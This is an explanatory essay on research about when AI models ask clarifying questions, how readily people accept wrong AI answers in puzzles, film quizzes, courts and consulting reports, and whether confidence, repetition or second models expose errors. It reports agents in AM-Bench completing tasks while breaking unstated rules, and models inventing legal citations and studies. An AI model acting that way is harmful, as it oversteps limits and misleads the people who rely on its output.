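Asking a question might help a model recommend the right foundation to the owner of a building site, which a general answer or an abstention would not do. Decision theory gives a way to measure the value of a question. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the expected result of the best action after the reply, minus the expected result of the best action now. Suppose the wrong foundation costs £100,000 and 5% of sites flood. Recommending the standard foundation to everyone loses £5,000 per owner on average, and a question about flooding removes that loss. The model should ask unless answering costs an owner more than £5,000, even though 95 owners in 100 will say that their site is dry. A question about the colour of the front door has no value,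 because no reply would change which foundation the model recommends.

Rewards for asking differ in how closely they follow this idea. In *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed or blurred a necessary fact in each of 120,000 reasoning problems and rewarded replies according to their type. The examples here answer an invented problem that asks how far a car travels in three hours without giving its speed.

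| Type of reply | Example | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the fact | "How fast is it going?" | 1.0 |
| Gives a conditional answer | "Three times its hourly speed" | 0.6 |
| Abstains | "The problem doesn't say" | 0.3 |
| States an assumption | "180 km, if it goes at 60 km/h" | −0.3 |
| Invents the fact silently | "180 km" | −1.0 |

On 274 new problems with missing facts, Qwen3-8B scored 51.7 after learning to ask for them, on a scale based on the same ranking. It scored 8.7 after training only on complete problems. A version that had learned to say "I don't know" scored 48.7, only three points below the version that asked, by this measure. The model never got replies to its questions, so the test can't show whether asking would have led to better answers.

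The training also made the model slightly worse at complete problems, lowering its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, from 93.9% to 91.5%. The drop seems to grow when too many of the training problems have missing facts. In a shorter training run, raising their share from 30% to 50% lowered GSM8K accuracy from 90.1% to 82.1%.

M R and colleagues rewarded the result of the conversation instead. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid between 1 and 15 details from each, and had a second model play a user who knew the full description. Qwen3-8B could ask one question per hidden detail before writing its own description, and its reward was the share of hidden details it recovered. Training raised that share from 27.7% to 78.2%. When they couldn't ask questions, the trained and untrained versions both recovered about 14%, so the improvement came from better questions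 rather than better guesses.

The trained model's questions were over 20 words longer, and the simulated user's answers were also longer. When the model could decide when to stop, it usually asked too few questions and recovered 7 to 13 points less.

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) describes a reward for each question an agent asks the user. A second model, kept fixed during training, estimates the probability of the right answer with and without the user's reply. The reward is the natural logarithm of the first probability divided by the second. If a reply about flooding raises the probability of the right foundation from 0.05 to 0.90, the reward is ln 18, or about 2.9. If the reply leaves the probability unchanged, the reward is zero.

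Models that ask more questions don't necessarily do better work. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports an experiment with simulated office tasks in which GPT-5.2 asked questions in 52% of its sessions and succeeded in 3%, while Claude asked far less often and succeeded in 11%. With 100 sessions per model, the gap is only eight successes, and the models differ in many other ways, so the result doesn't show that asking did any harm. How often models ask needless questions also seems to vary. On one task in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), the over-questioning rate was 4 to 8% for GPT-5, 16 to 23% for the smaller GPT-5-mini and 2 to 3% for Gemini 3 Flash.

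### What developers ask for and what models do

OpenAI and Anthropic have published guidelines that favour admitting uncertainty but discourage needless hedging. The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, came out in May 2024 and ranked possible replies from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. It also told models to ask instead of guessing when a live user's request was materially unclear, but not to ask by default when no user was there to reply. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says the model should be calibrated and open about its confidence, and lists needless caveats among the faults of an over-cautious model.

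In tests, models have asked for clarification much less often than such rules suggest. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, more than half of them ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60 to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When given the questions to answer, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous ones. Supplying relevant Wikipedia passages made the models ask even less. The 60 to 80% figure may overstate how well the models recognised ambiguity, because most of them also labelled many clear questions as ambiguous. The models were also old, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

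In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4, as *agents*, which use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. They took 48 tasks and either left out the goal, background information or rules, or made them vague. Each model ran in four *harnesses*, the programs that give a model its tools and manage what it sees. Agents asked for clarification in about 9 to 11% of the incomplete tasks in three of the harnesses and in 27% in the fourth, so a developer can affect how often a model asks through the harness, without retraining the model.

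| What the task left out | Tasks completed | Completed within the rules | Estimate if every request had been answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 76.5% | – |
| The goal | 13.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| The rules | 77.5% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

When the goal was missing, agents often stopped or asked. When a rule was missing, such as a ban on opening certain files, they finished as many tasks as usual and broke the rule every time. Marking an agent down for breaking a rule nobody had mentioned is harsh, but the result shows why asking is hard to learn. An agent notices a missing goal because it can't proceed without one, but a task without its rules looks complete, as does a building plan without a flood map. Answering the agents' questions would have helped little in these cases because they rarely asked any.

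### Do users want models that hedge?

A common objection is that a company would lose customers if it trained its models to express more doubt, because users dislike hedges such as "probably" or "it depends". There is some evidence that people dislike hedging. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues (2024) examined human ratings of the kind developers use in post-training and found that raters were biased against replies that expressed uncertainty. Su and Cardie suspect that such ratings teach models not to mention ambiguity they can detect, but they didn't test this by training a model on different ratings.

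A rater who prefers the more confident of two replies usually isn't affected if it is wrong, so these ratings may understate how much doubt people want when they have to act on the advice. Some hedges are also more useful than others. "Consult a professional" would fit almost any building question, while "unless the site floods" gives the owner something specific to check.

Questions can save users time. M R and colleagues had 76 people try to recreate photographs with an image generator, using either the trained model or the original one. Participants could stop answering questions whenever they liked. Those using the trained model got closer to the photographs, answered fewer questions and finished sooner. But participants could earn a bonus for good matches, so they had more reason to put up with questions than someone who just wants a quick answer.

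## How often do people accept wrong answers from AI?

Better training makes wrong answers rarer, but some still reach users, and the harm depends on whether people accept them. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term *automation bias* in 1996, in work on automated aids such as those in aircraft cockpits. It means the tendency to let an aid's output replace one's own checking. This causes errors of omission, when someone misses a problem because the aid gave no warning, and errors of commission, when someone follows a wrong recommendation. Over-reliance on a chatbot usually leads to the second kind.

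### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested 1,372 people in three experiments and a small online repeat of the first. They used seven puzzles of a type that has an intuitive but wrong answer. In the best-known example of the type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together would cost $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents.

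Most participants had an optional chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4o next to each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the model randomly give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short, confident explanation in both cases.

The first experiment took place in a university laboratory with 359 people, a third of whom had no chatbot. People without a chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with one got 71.0% right when it was correct, 25 points above that baseline, and 31.5% right when it was wrong, 14 points below (the paper's abstract gives 15). They opened the chat on just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

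The 80% figure overstates the chatbot's influence because some people who followed its wrong answers would have given them anyway. Those answers were the ones people tend to think of first, and people without a chatbot got more than half of the puzzles wrong. The change in accuracy is a better measure of the harm, but it averages over all the puzzles, including those where people never opened the chat. If the chatbot affected answers only when people opened it, the overall loss of 14 points means a loss of about 27 points on the puzzles where they did.

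People in this experiment rarely rejected the chatbot's correct answers, and they lost far more right answers by not opening the chat. For every 100 puzzles on which the chatbot was right, they opened it on 54 and rejected its answer on about 4. They got 29 of the 100 wrong, so at least 25 of those errors came on puzzles where they hadn't opened the chat.

Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65 to 77 out of 100, although the chatbot was wrong about half the time. People who happened to get more wrong advice were not clearly less confident.

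Shaw and Nave call this uncritical acceptance *cognitive surrender*, as opposed to *cognitive offloading*, in which a person uses a tool but keeps thinking about the problem. But the experiments recorded people's answers and not their reasoning, so someone who worked through the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing counts as having surrendered, just like someone who copied the answer without reading the puzzle.

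### Time pressure, pay and personal traits

In the second experiment, 228 of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. On a puzzle without the chatbot, accuracy was 32.6% with the time limit and 46.9% without it. Once people had opened the chat, they were no more likely to follow a wrong answer with the limit (72%) than without it (75%).

Accuracy was 47% among people with unlimited time and no chatbot. Among people with a time limit who used the chatbot at least twice, accuracy was 71% when the chatbot was right and 12% when it was wrong. These people had chosen to use the chatbot often, so they may differ from the rest in other ways.

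The third experiment, with 450 people, tested whether money and feedback would make people more careful. About half earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42% of the wrong answers they saw in the chat, compared with 20% for people who got neither pay nor feedback. They also accepted slightly more of the right ones (92%, compared with 88%), so they were better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious.

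Shaw and Nave then combined data from all the experiments and looked at the cases where someone had opened the chat and the chatbot was wrong.

| | Followed the wrong answer | Rejected it and solved the puzzle | Rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions together | 73% | 20% | 7% |
| 30-second limit | 80% | 6% | 14% |
| Pay and feedback | 58% | 37% | 5% |

Rejecting a wrong answer helps only if the person can then find the right one, and people in a hurry usually couldn't. Shaw and Nave counted unfinished puzzles as wrong, so some of the 14% may have run out of time.

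The experiment combined pay with feedback, so it can't show which of them mattered. Outside a laboratory, people often have something at stake, but they rarely learn within seconds that a chatbot's answer was wrong.

The package also raised accuracy on the one puzzle each person attempted without the chatbot, and by more than on the others.

| Accuracy | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
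|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The unpaid group scored 12 points lower with a chatbot that gave wrong answers than with no chatbot, and the paid group scored 19 points lower. People who were trying harder could solve more of the puzzles themselves, so they had more right answers to lose.

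Participants also filled in short questionnaires and took a two-minute intelligence test. In the first experiment, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and people with higher test scores were less likely to. For someone who would otherwise follow 80% of wrong answers, trusting AI more by one standard deviation (a typical difference between people) would raise that to about 93%, while scoring one standard deviation higher on the test would lower it to about 48%.

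People who enjoy effortful thinking did better when the chatbot was wrong, perhaps because they opened it less often. In the second experiment, only trust in AI predicted who followed the chatbot's advice. But people rated their trust after the puzzles, so using the chatbot may have changed their ratings.

### Film questions and "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) focuses on whether people are willing to give no answer, which the puzzle experiments did not measure. Its five experiments asked 3,132 people about small visual details in six films, such as the colour of the turtle in Enzo d'Alò's *Momo*. People could decline to answer any question, and some could consult an AI model, StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash.

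The researchers picked details that web pages rarely mention, so that the model would usually be wrong. In the first experiment (1a), people queried the model directly, but about one request in ten failed. After that, the researchers showed one of three stored replies to each question. For example, Asenath has a pet cat in *Joseph: King of Dreams*, but the stored replies gave her a monkey, a falcon and a dove.

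Blank replies and random typing counted as "I don't know". In experiments 2 to 4, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, while "I don't know" cost nothing.

| Experiment | Pay for accuracy | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Right without AI | Right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
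| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The share of "I don't know" answers in experiment 2 was low even without AI, perhaps because a question about confidence after each answer encouraged guessing. The researchers dropped that question from the later experiments. In experiment 4, the AI's reply appeared automatically, as summaries do in many search engines. "I don't know" answers nearly disappeared there too, so advice can affect people who didn't ask for it.

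The unpaid groups with AI seem to have copied nearly every reply. By the paper's answer key, one or two of the 18 stored replies were acceptable (the key allows "green" for the turtle, for example), so someone who copied them all would have been right between 6% and 11% of the time. These groups were right 7% to 11% of the time.

The advice also replaced right answers. In experiment 2, the unpaid group with AI gave about 33 more wrong answers per hundred questions than the unpaid group without it. It gave 16 fewer "I don't know" replies and 18 fewer right answers, which don't add up to exactly 33 because of rounding. So some people would have answered correctly if they hadn't seen the AI's reply. Average confidence was 76 out of 100 with AI and 30 without it.

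Paying participants helped a little. In experiment 3, paid participants consulted the AI on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for unpaid participants. They also said "I don't know" more often and got more answers right. Earlier research on automation bias similarly found that people follow fewer wrong recommendations when they have to account for their accuracy.

But the paid participants were still far from the best strategy. Under the payment rule, as with a penalty of 1 in Kalai and colleagues' scoring scheme, answering is worthwhile on average only when the chance of being right is above 50%. In experiment 3, participants under the rule could have avoided any loss by answering "I don't know" to all six questions, but they lost an average of about 3 cents without AI and about 36 cents with it.

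Marcoccia and colleagues contrast this with research showing that people tend to discount advice from other people, moving only about a third of the way towards it. The comparison is a little unfair to their participants, because someone estimating a number can move part of the way towards advice, while someone naming the colour of a turtle can only accept or reject it.

### Is it sensible to defer to AI?

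These people may have behaved reasonably. If a tool is usually right, and right more often than its user, accepting all its answers gives better results than rejecting them all, and checking each one takes time. Shaw and Nave grant that deferring to a better system can be the best choice. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't explain their results, because the advice in their experiments was nearly always wrong.

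That argument isn't convincing, because the participants couldn't have known how bad the advice was. Nobody told them which model they were using or whether their answers were right. They had presumably used chatbots that answer most factual questions correctly. A paid participant who believed the AI was right 80% of the time would expect to gain 6 cents on each question by copying it. An average confidence of 76 is about what one would expect from people who believed this.

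The belief would also have been roughly correct for a better model. Marcoccia and colleagues used Step 3.5 Flash partly because it was easy to build into their survey and partly because they needed a model that was reliably wrong. When they put the same six questions to leading models, all of them failed the hardest one, about a character's car, but they often got the others right. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each got five right by the paper's answer key. Someone who copied either model would have done much better than people without AI, getting 83% right instead of about 28%.

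Because the researchers randomly assigned people to groups, the film experiments show that having an answer available makes people much less willing to say "I don't know". They also show how much accuracy people lose when that answer is wrong. They can't show that people's trust was unreasonable, or what people would do with a model that is usually right, which Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge they did not test.

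The puzzles provide a fairer test of the objection, because the chatbot was right about half the time and anyone could check its answers with simple arithmetic. Suppose people are right on a share *U* of puzzles without a chatbot, *R* when it is right and *W* when it is wrong. If the chatbot is right a share *r* of the time, access to it raises accuracy when

$$r > \frac{U - W}{R - W}$$

In the first experiment, the threshold was (45.8 − 31.5)/(71.0 − 31.5), or 36%, so a chatbot that was wrong half the time still helped, raising average accuracy from 46% to about 51%. With pay and feedback, people solved more puzzles on their own, which raised the threshold to 53%, and the same chatbot no longer helped (63% accuracy with it and 64% without it). The formula assumes that people would follow advice at the same rate however accurate the chatbot was, which the experiments didn't test.

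So deferring often made sense on average, but people could have done better by being more selective. In the third experiment, participants without pay or feedback followed 80% of wrong answers and 88% of right ones. Those who had both followed 58% of wrong answers and 92% of right ones. Many people could spot a wrong answer when they had a reason to look. The first group didn't necessarily behave foolishly, though, since nothing depended on their answers and checking took effort.

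Shaw and Nave point out that if people deferred to the chatbot because they believed it was accurate, feedback should have weakened their deference. They take the remaining 58% as evidence of surrender. But each person saw only six puzzles with the chatbot, so the average includes early puzzles that people answered before they could have learned that the chatbot made mistakes.

Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026), in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, gave people better grounds for trusting the AI. Their 917 participants answered questions about news and history in three rounds, using short or long YouTube videos. One question was what the thieves dropped in the 2025 Louvre robbery. Some participants had only the videos, and others also had an assistant based on Gemini 3 Flash. One group with the assistant got accurate answers from it in the first two rounds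 and then, without warning, mostly plausible but wrong ones in the third.

The figures below are for the long videos, which lasted one to five minutes. Several come from combining the differences the paper reports.

| | Accuracy after watching the relevant part | Accuracy without watching it |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 86% | 50% |
| Helpful assistant | 93% | 85% |
| Deceptive assistant (third round) | 81% | 17% |

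Asking the helpful assistant was about as accurate as watching the video without one, and people who had the assistant finished the long-video rounds roughly a quarter faster, so it is hard to criticise them for relying on it. As the rounds went on, more people relied on the assistant alone. In the third round, about 60% of answers in the deceptive group came from people who hadn't watched the relevant part. Their accuracy fell sharply, but their average confidence stayed near 4.5 out of 5.

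People who watched the video mostly avoided being misled when the assistant was wrong, but they chose to watch, so they may have been more careful in general. Some people seemed to become suspicious. With the deceptive assistant, 13.8% of people asked it and then watched the relevant part, compared with 9.9% with the helpful one. For videos under a minute, which are quicker to check, the shares were 15.7% and 7.9%.

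This experiment measures what happens when a tool people have come to trust suddenly fails. It can't show how often that happens in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately made nearly every answer in the round wrong. A real assistant's errors are usually scattered among right answers, so a person who checked everything would spend most of that time confirming correct answers. People who always defer to the tool may also gradually lose the skill to work without it.

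### Wrong answers in clinics, courts and consultants' reports

Professionals also accept wrong answers at work, where the stakes are much higher. In the African primary care study, clinicians seemed to follow 58% of the potentially harmful recommendations at least in part. Shaw and Nave's participants followed wrong answers at the same rate when they had pay and feedback, but the tasks were very different.

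The longest record of people accepting wrong answers from AI comes from courts. In 2023, a judge in Manhattan penalised two lawyers for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, now keeps a database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI. It held an estimated 712 decisions at the end of 2025, about 90% of them from that year (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025), and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

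Most of these cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). A separate British count reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October, according to *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026). Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* reports that the problem has persisted despite training courses for lawyers and court orders on the use of AI.

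The number of new cases now seems to be falling. Charlotin's database lists 462 from the first quarter of 2026, 435 from the second, 376 from the third and 117 from the fourth up to late November. Recording delays may explain part of the fall. If the quarterly figures and the total count the same things, 944 of the cases date from before 2026. The database held only about 712 when that year began, so more than 200 older cases must have been added later, and the counts for the latest quarters may grow in the same way.

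Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools for the decline. If he's right, lawyers are receiving fewer invented cases but may not be checking more carefully. He also thinks the total is small, all things considered. The total is hard to turn into a rate because nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write. But AI use in law is growing, so a drop in cases would be a real improvement. In a survey that Hicks cites, 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier.

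The database also captures some mistakes better than others. Anyone can look up a citation and find that the case doesn't exist. Hicks describes errors that are harder to see, such as a real case that doesn't support the point, a ruling that a higher court has since set aside, or a concession the client didn't need to make. A lawyer who accepts one of these errors may never find out, and the judge may not either.

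Large consulting firms have had similar trouble. According to *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025), a Deloitte report on healthcare staffing for a Canadian province cited several nonexistent studies under the names of real researchers. TechRadar's *PwC left red-faced after being caught using AI hallucinations and fake citations* describes invented citations and footnotes in several PwC reports from 2024 to 2026.

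Such reports have no public count comparable to Charlotin's database, and the known cases are those in which a reader noticed the errors. In June 2026, KPMG withdrew a report about companies' use of AI after the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service and others said that its claims about them were untrue (Constantin, 2026, *KPMG pulled its AI report*). Those organisations could recognise the errors because they knew how they used AI, but most readers of the report lacked that knowledge.

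## Do confidence, repetition or a second model reveal an error?

Readers who don't know enough to recognise an error often judge an answer by how confident the model sounds, or check it by asking again or trying a second model. These methods can expose mistakes that vary between attempts or models, but they are much less effective at exposing stable errors, which a model repeats each time.

### How to score a warning sign

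Researchers usually score a warning sign by its *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect sign scores 1 and a coin toss scores 0.5. A score below 0.5 means that wrong answers tend to look more trustworthy than right ones.

Suppose a model gives three right answers with confidences of 95%, 85% and 70%, and two wrong ones with 80% and 60%. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives six pairs. The wrong answer has the lower confidence in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

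The user still has to choose a cutoff for the score. Rejecting every answer below 65% catches one error and discards no right answers, while rejecting every answer below 82% catches both errors but also discards a right answer.

### Words that a document redefines

Contracts and technical manuals often give a familiar word a special meaning and define it in only one place. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao (2026) tested what models do when they can't see that definition. In one distribution agreement, "Trademarks" covers only the names in Exhibit A, and a separate clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. That clause doesn't require the distributor to report a confusingly similar name that isn't in the exhibit, though the usual meaning of the word suggests it does. When asked about such a name, GPT-5.6 Terra answered wrongly without the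 definition and correctly with it.

Nothing in the reporting clause indicates the narrow meaning, so reading that clause alone wouldn't lower a model's confidence. A model can easily end up with only that clause, because many systems search a long document and pass the model just a few passages. In Wu and Xiao's tests on contracts, those passages included the relevant definition 29% to 44% of the time.

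For a more controlled test, they made up vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group and asked multiple-choice questions without giving the definitions.

| Kind of word | DeepSeek V4 Flash, wrong | GPT-6 Astra, wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Common word with a new meaning | 44% | 37% |
| Invented word | 25% | 13% |
| Common word used normally | 15% | 4% |

Both models did worse on redefined words than on words they could never have seen before. A missing definition is easier to notice when the word is invented, because a familiar word already has a usual meaning. The GPT models had little trouble using a definition when they were given one. In a separate test with the new meaning in the prompt, GPT-6 Astra followed it on 99.8% of the items and GPT-5.6 Terra on 95.0%, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash followed it on only 63.0%.

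Models drafted the questions and the answer keys, which weakens the evidence. Two models later checked 20 questions from each collection against the sources. Both supported the key for 18 of the made-up vocabulary questions and 13 of the contract questions, but for only 3 from Reddit glossaries and 5 from the documentation of a cryptocurrency exchange. One of the researchers also reviewed 27 questions, most of them disputed, and judged 14 faulty or impossible to settle from the source. Removing these hardly changed the main results. The made-up vocabulary questions therefore provide the best evidence, but Wu and Xiao designed the questions to expose this kind of mistake, so the error rates don't show how often users run into it.

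### Confidence and repetition on those errors

DeepSeek V4 Flash first answered 761 of the made-up vocabulary questions by greedy decoding, then answered each one ten more times by sampling. The AUROC figures come from 456 of these questions.

| Kind of word | First answer wrong | Same wrong answer all ten times | Majority vote still wrong | AUROC, disagreement among the ten | AUROC, stated confidence |
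|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redefined | 168 | 44% | 65% | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Invented | 40 | 30% | 58% | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Used normally | 21 | 33% | 43% | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| All | 229 | 41% | 62% | 0.62 | 0.62 |

On redefined words, neither sign did much better than chance. Stated confidence scored 0.46, which isn't reliably worse than chance because its 95% interval runs from 0.38 to 0.55. Confidence was more useful on invented words, perhaps because an unfamiliar word can lower the model's confidence.

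Majority voting corrected 87 of the 229 errors, but that count may overstate its benefit, because the greedy and sampled runs probably differed in something besides the sampling. In 61 of the 87 cases, all ten samples gave the right answer although the greedy answer was wrong. If the model picked an option directly, the greedy answer was the most probable one, so the right answer had a probability of at most 50%. Ten samples in a row would then all be right less than once in a thousand times.

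Confidence became more informative once a model had the missing information. Wu and Xiao also tested Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that reports a confidence score with each answer. Without definitions, the score's AUROC was 0.64 on both the made-up vocabulary and the contracts. With a short explanation of each term, it rose to 0.82 on the vocabulary and 0.87 on the contracts. The explanations also cut Jev's error rate on the vocabulary from 42% to 5%, so the remaining errors may simply have been easier to spot.

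Ranking questions by how little probability a small open model gave the correct option predicted DeepSeek's mistakes with an AUROC of 0.85. This method requires the answer key, so it can help people who build tests choose which questions to review, but it can't help someone who doesn't know the right answer.

### Errors that repetition can catch

Repetition works best when a model is guessing. Asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model may answer "KRAS G12C", which is right, on one attempt and "KRAS G12D" on the next. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, built a detector for this kind of error. It groups sampled replies by meaning, as Nakkiran and colleagues did, and measures how widely they spread over the groups:

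$$H = -\sum_k P(k \mid x)\,\ln P(k \mid x)$$

Here *P*(*k* | *x*) is the share of replies with meaning *k*. If ten replies all name Canberra, even in different wording, the *semantic entropy* *H* is 0. If six name Canberra, three Sydney and one Melbourne, *H* is about 0.90. If they name ten different cities, it is about 2.30.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, most of them factual, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for a similar measure that treated every wording as a different answer. The models tested are now old. Farquhar and colleagues state that the method doesn't help when a model is systematically wrong. This follows from the formula, since ten replies of "Sydney" also give an entropy of 0.

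*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) separated errors that varied between attempts from errors that a model repeated in all 15 samples. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on the varying errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on the repeated ones. The low scores follow almost automatically from how the paper defined a repeated error, so its comparison of model sizes is more informative. In the Qwen and Llama families, larger models made far fewer varying errors, but repeated errors stayed about as common or became slightly more so. If that trend continues, repetition will catch a shrinking share of the remaining errors.

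*Unstable Intelligence* (2025) gives an idea of how useful repetition is in practice. Cicek, Ulu and colleagues asked GPT-5 mini ten times whether each of 719 hypotheses from published marketing and management articles was true. They counted an answer as right if it matched the published finding.

| Result over ten attempts | Share of hypotheses |
|---|---|
| Right every time | 72.9% |
| Mixed | 13.2% |
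| Wrong every time | 13.9% |

The model was right 80% of the time overall, but only about 54% of the time on hypotheses where its answers were mixed, so inconsistency was a good reason for doubt. Still, setting aside all of those hypotheses would raise accuracy on the rest only to 84%, because about 70% of all the wrong answers concerned hypotheses that the model got wrong every time.

Cicek and colleagues recommend asking the same question repeatedly to detect "instability or bias". Their results support this for instability, but repetition is unlikely to reveal the bias they found, because that bias pushes every attempt the same way. The model had a strong tendency to call hypotheses true, so it was right on only 16.4% of those that the studies had not supported.

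### Asking again in the same conversation

In these experiments, the model made each attempt without seeing its earlier answers. A user who repeats the question in the same conversation is running a different test, because the first answer is now part of the prompt.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, found that a model is more likely to reply with a sentence if it appears in the prompt, even if the sentence is false. When they put a false statement such as "Tokyo is part of France" before a question about Tokyo's country, average accuracy across six small open models fell from 74% to 47%. Models trained to follow instructions lost less accuracy than their pretrained versions, but all of them lost some.

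They also put a model's own earlier answer before the question, which is closer to what happens when a user asks again. Average accuracy fell from 74% to 70%, and no model gained more than about two points, so seeing the earlier answer did little to help the models correct it. On questions of opinion, the new reply usually took the same side as the earlier one. Larger models were generally less prone to repeating the prompt, so current chatbots may be less affected. But an answer repeated in the same conversation is still poor evidence that it is correct, since the model may be following its own first reply.

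Asking again in a new conversation removes the first answer from the prompt, but the reply still comes from the same model. *Statistically Supported LLM Ingredient and Recipe Data Collection in Computational Nutrition* (2026) points out that repeated samples from a model share any systematic mistake, so averaging them can't remove it. Ten new conversations give a better estimate of how often the model will answer "Sydney", but they add no evidence about which city is Australia's capital.

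### Asking a second model

A second model has different weights, but it may make the same mistake for the same reason. In Wu and Xiao's test, DeepSeek V4 Flash also failed 78% of the made-up vocabulary questions that GPT-6 Astra got wrong. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been 29%. The published rates imply roughly these counts:

| | DeepSeek right | DeepSeek wrong |
|---|---|---|
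| Astra right | 308 | 65 |
| Astra wrong | 18 | 65 |

Suppose someone using Astra treats any disagreement with DeepSeek as a warning. DeepSeek's right answers would expose 18 of Astra's 83 errors, but its wrong answers would raise false alarms about 65 of Astra's right answers. The user would also catch some errors where both models were wrong but chose different options. Checking DeepSeek against Astra works much better, exposing at least 65 of DeepSeek's 130 errors with 18 false alarms, but a user with access to Astra, the stronger model, could have asked it to begin with.

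Shared errors also limit what a larger panel can do. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of right votes among *N* models, each right with probability *p*:

$$\text{Var} = \frac{p(1-p)}{N}\,\bigl(1 + (N-1)\rho\bigr)$$

The correlation ρ is 0 if the models err independently and 1 if they always err together. *N* correlated votes are equivalent to *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.3, ten votes are equivalent to 2.7 independent ones, and adding more models can't raise that number above about 3.3.

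Different models often make the same mistakes, at least on multiple-choice questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on exam questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random picks. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

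Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, found even closer agreement among 15 models. On average, 87% of the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with about 75% for the average model and 90.5% for the best. The vote would have helped anyone who didn't know which model was best, so the researchers' conclusion that voting does not help is too harsh.

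Agreement among models can also be misleading. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026), groups of models worked on a reworded version of a famous logic puzzle and agreed almost completely, mostly on wrong answers.

A panel is more useful when a problem has many possible wrong answers. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had models from four families solve each problem separately, then used their most common answer to choose among 12 solutions by one of them. On a 30-problem mathematics contest, this picked a right answer 57% of the time, compared with 37% for a majority vote among the 12 solutions and 30% when the model that wrote the solutions scored them itself.

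Liu also measured how often all the models gave the same wrong answer, an error that comparing their answers could not reveal. This never happened on the contest problems, where wrong answers were scattered over many numbers. It happened on 3% of the GPQA science questions and 14% of the MMLU-Pro questions, which have up to ten options.

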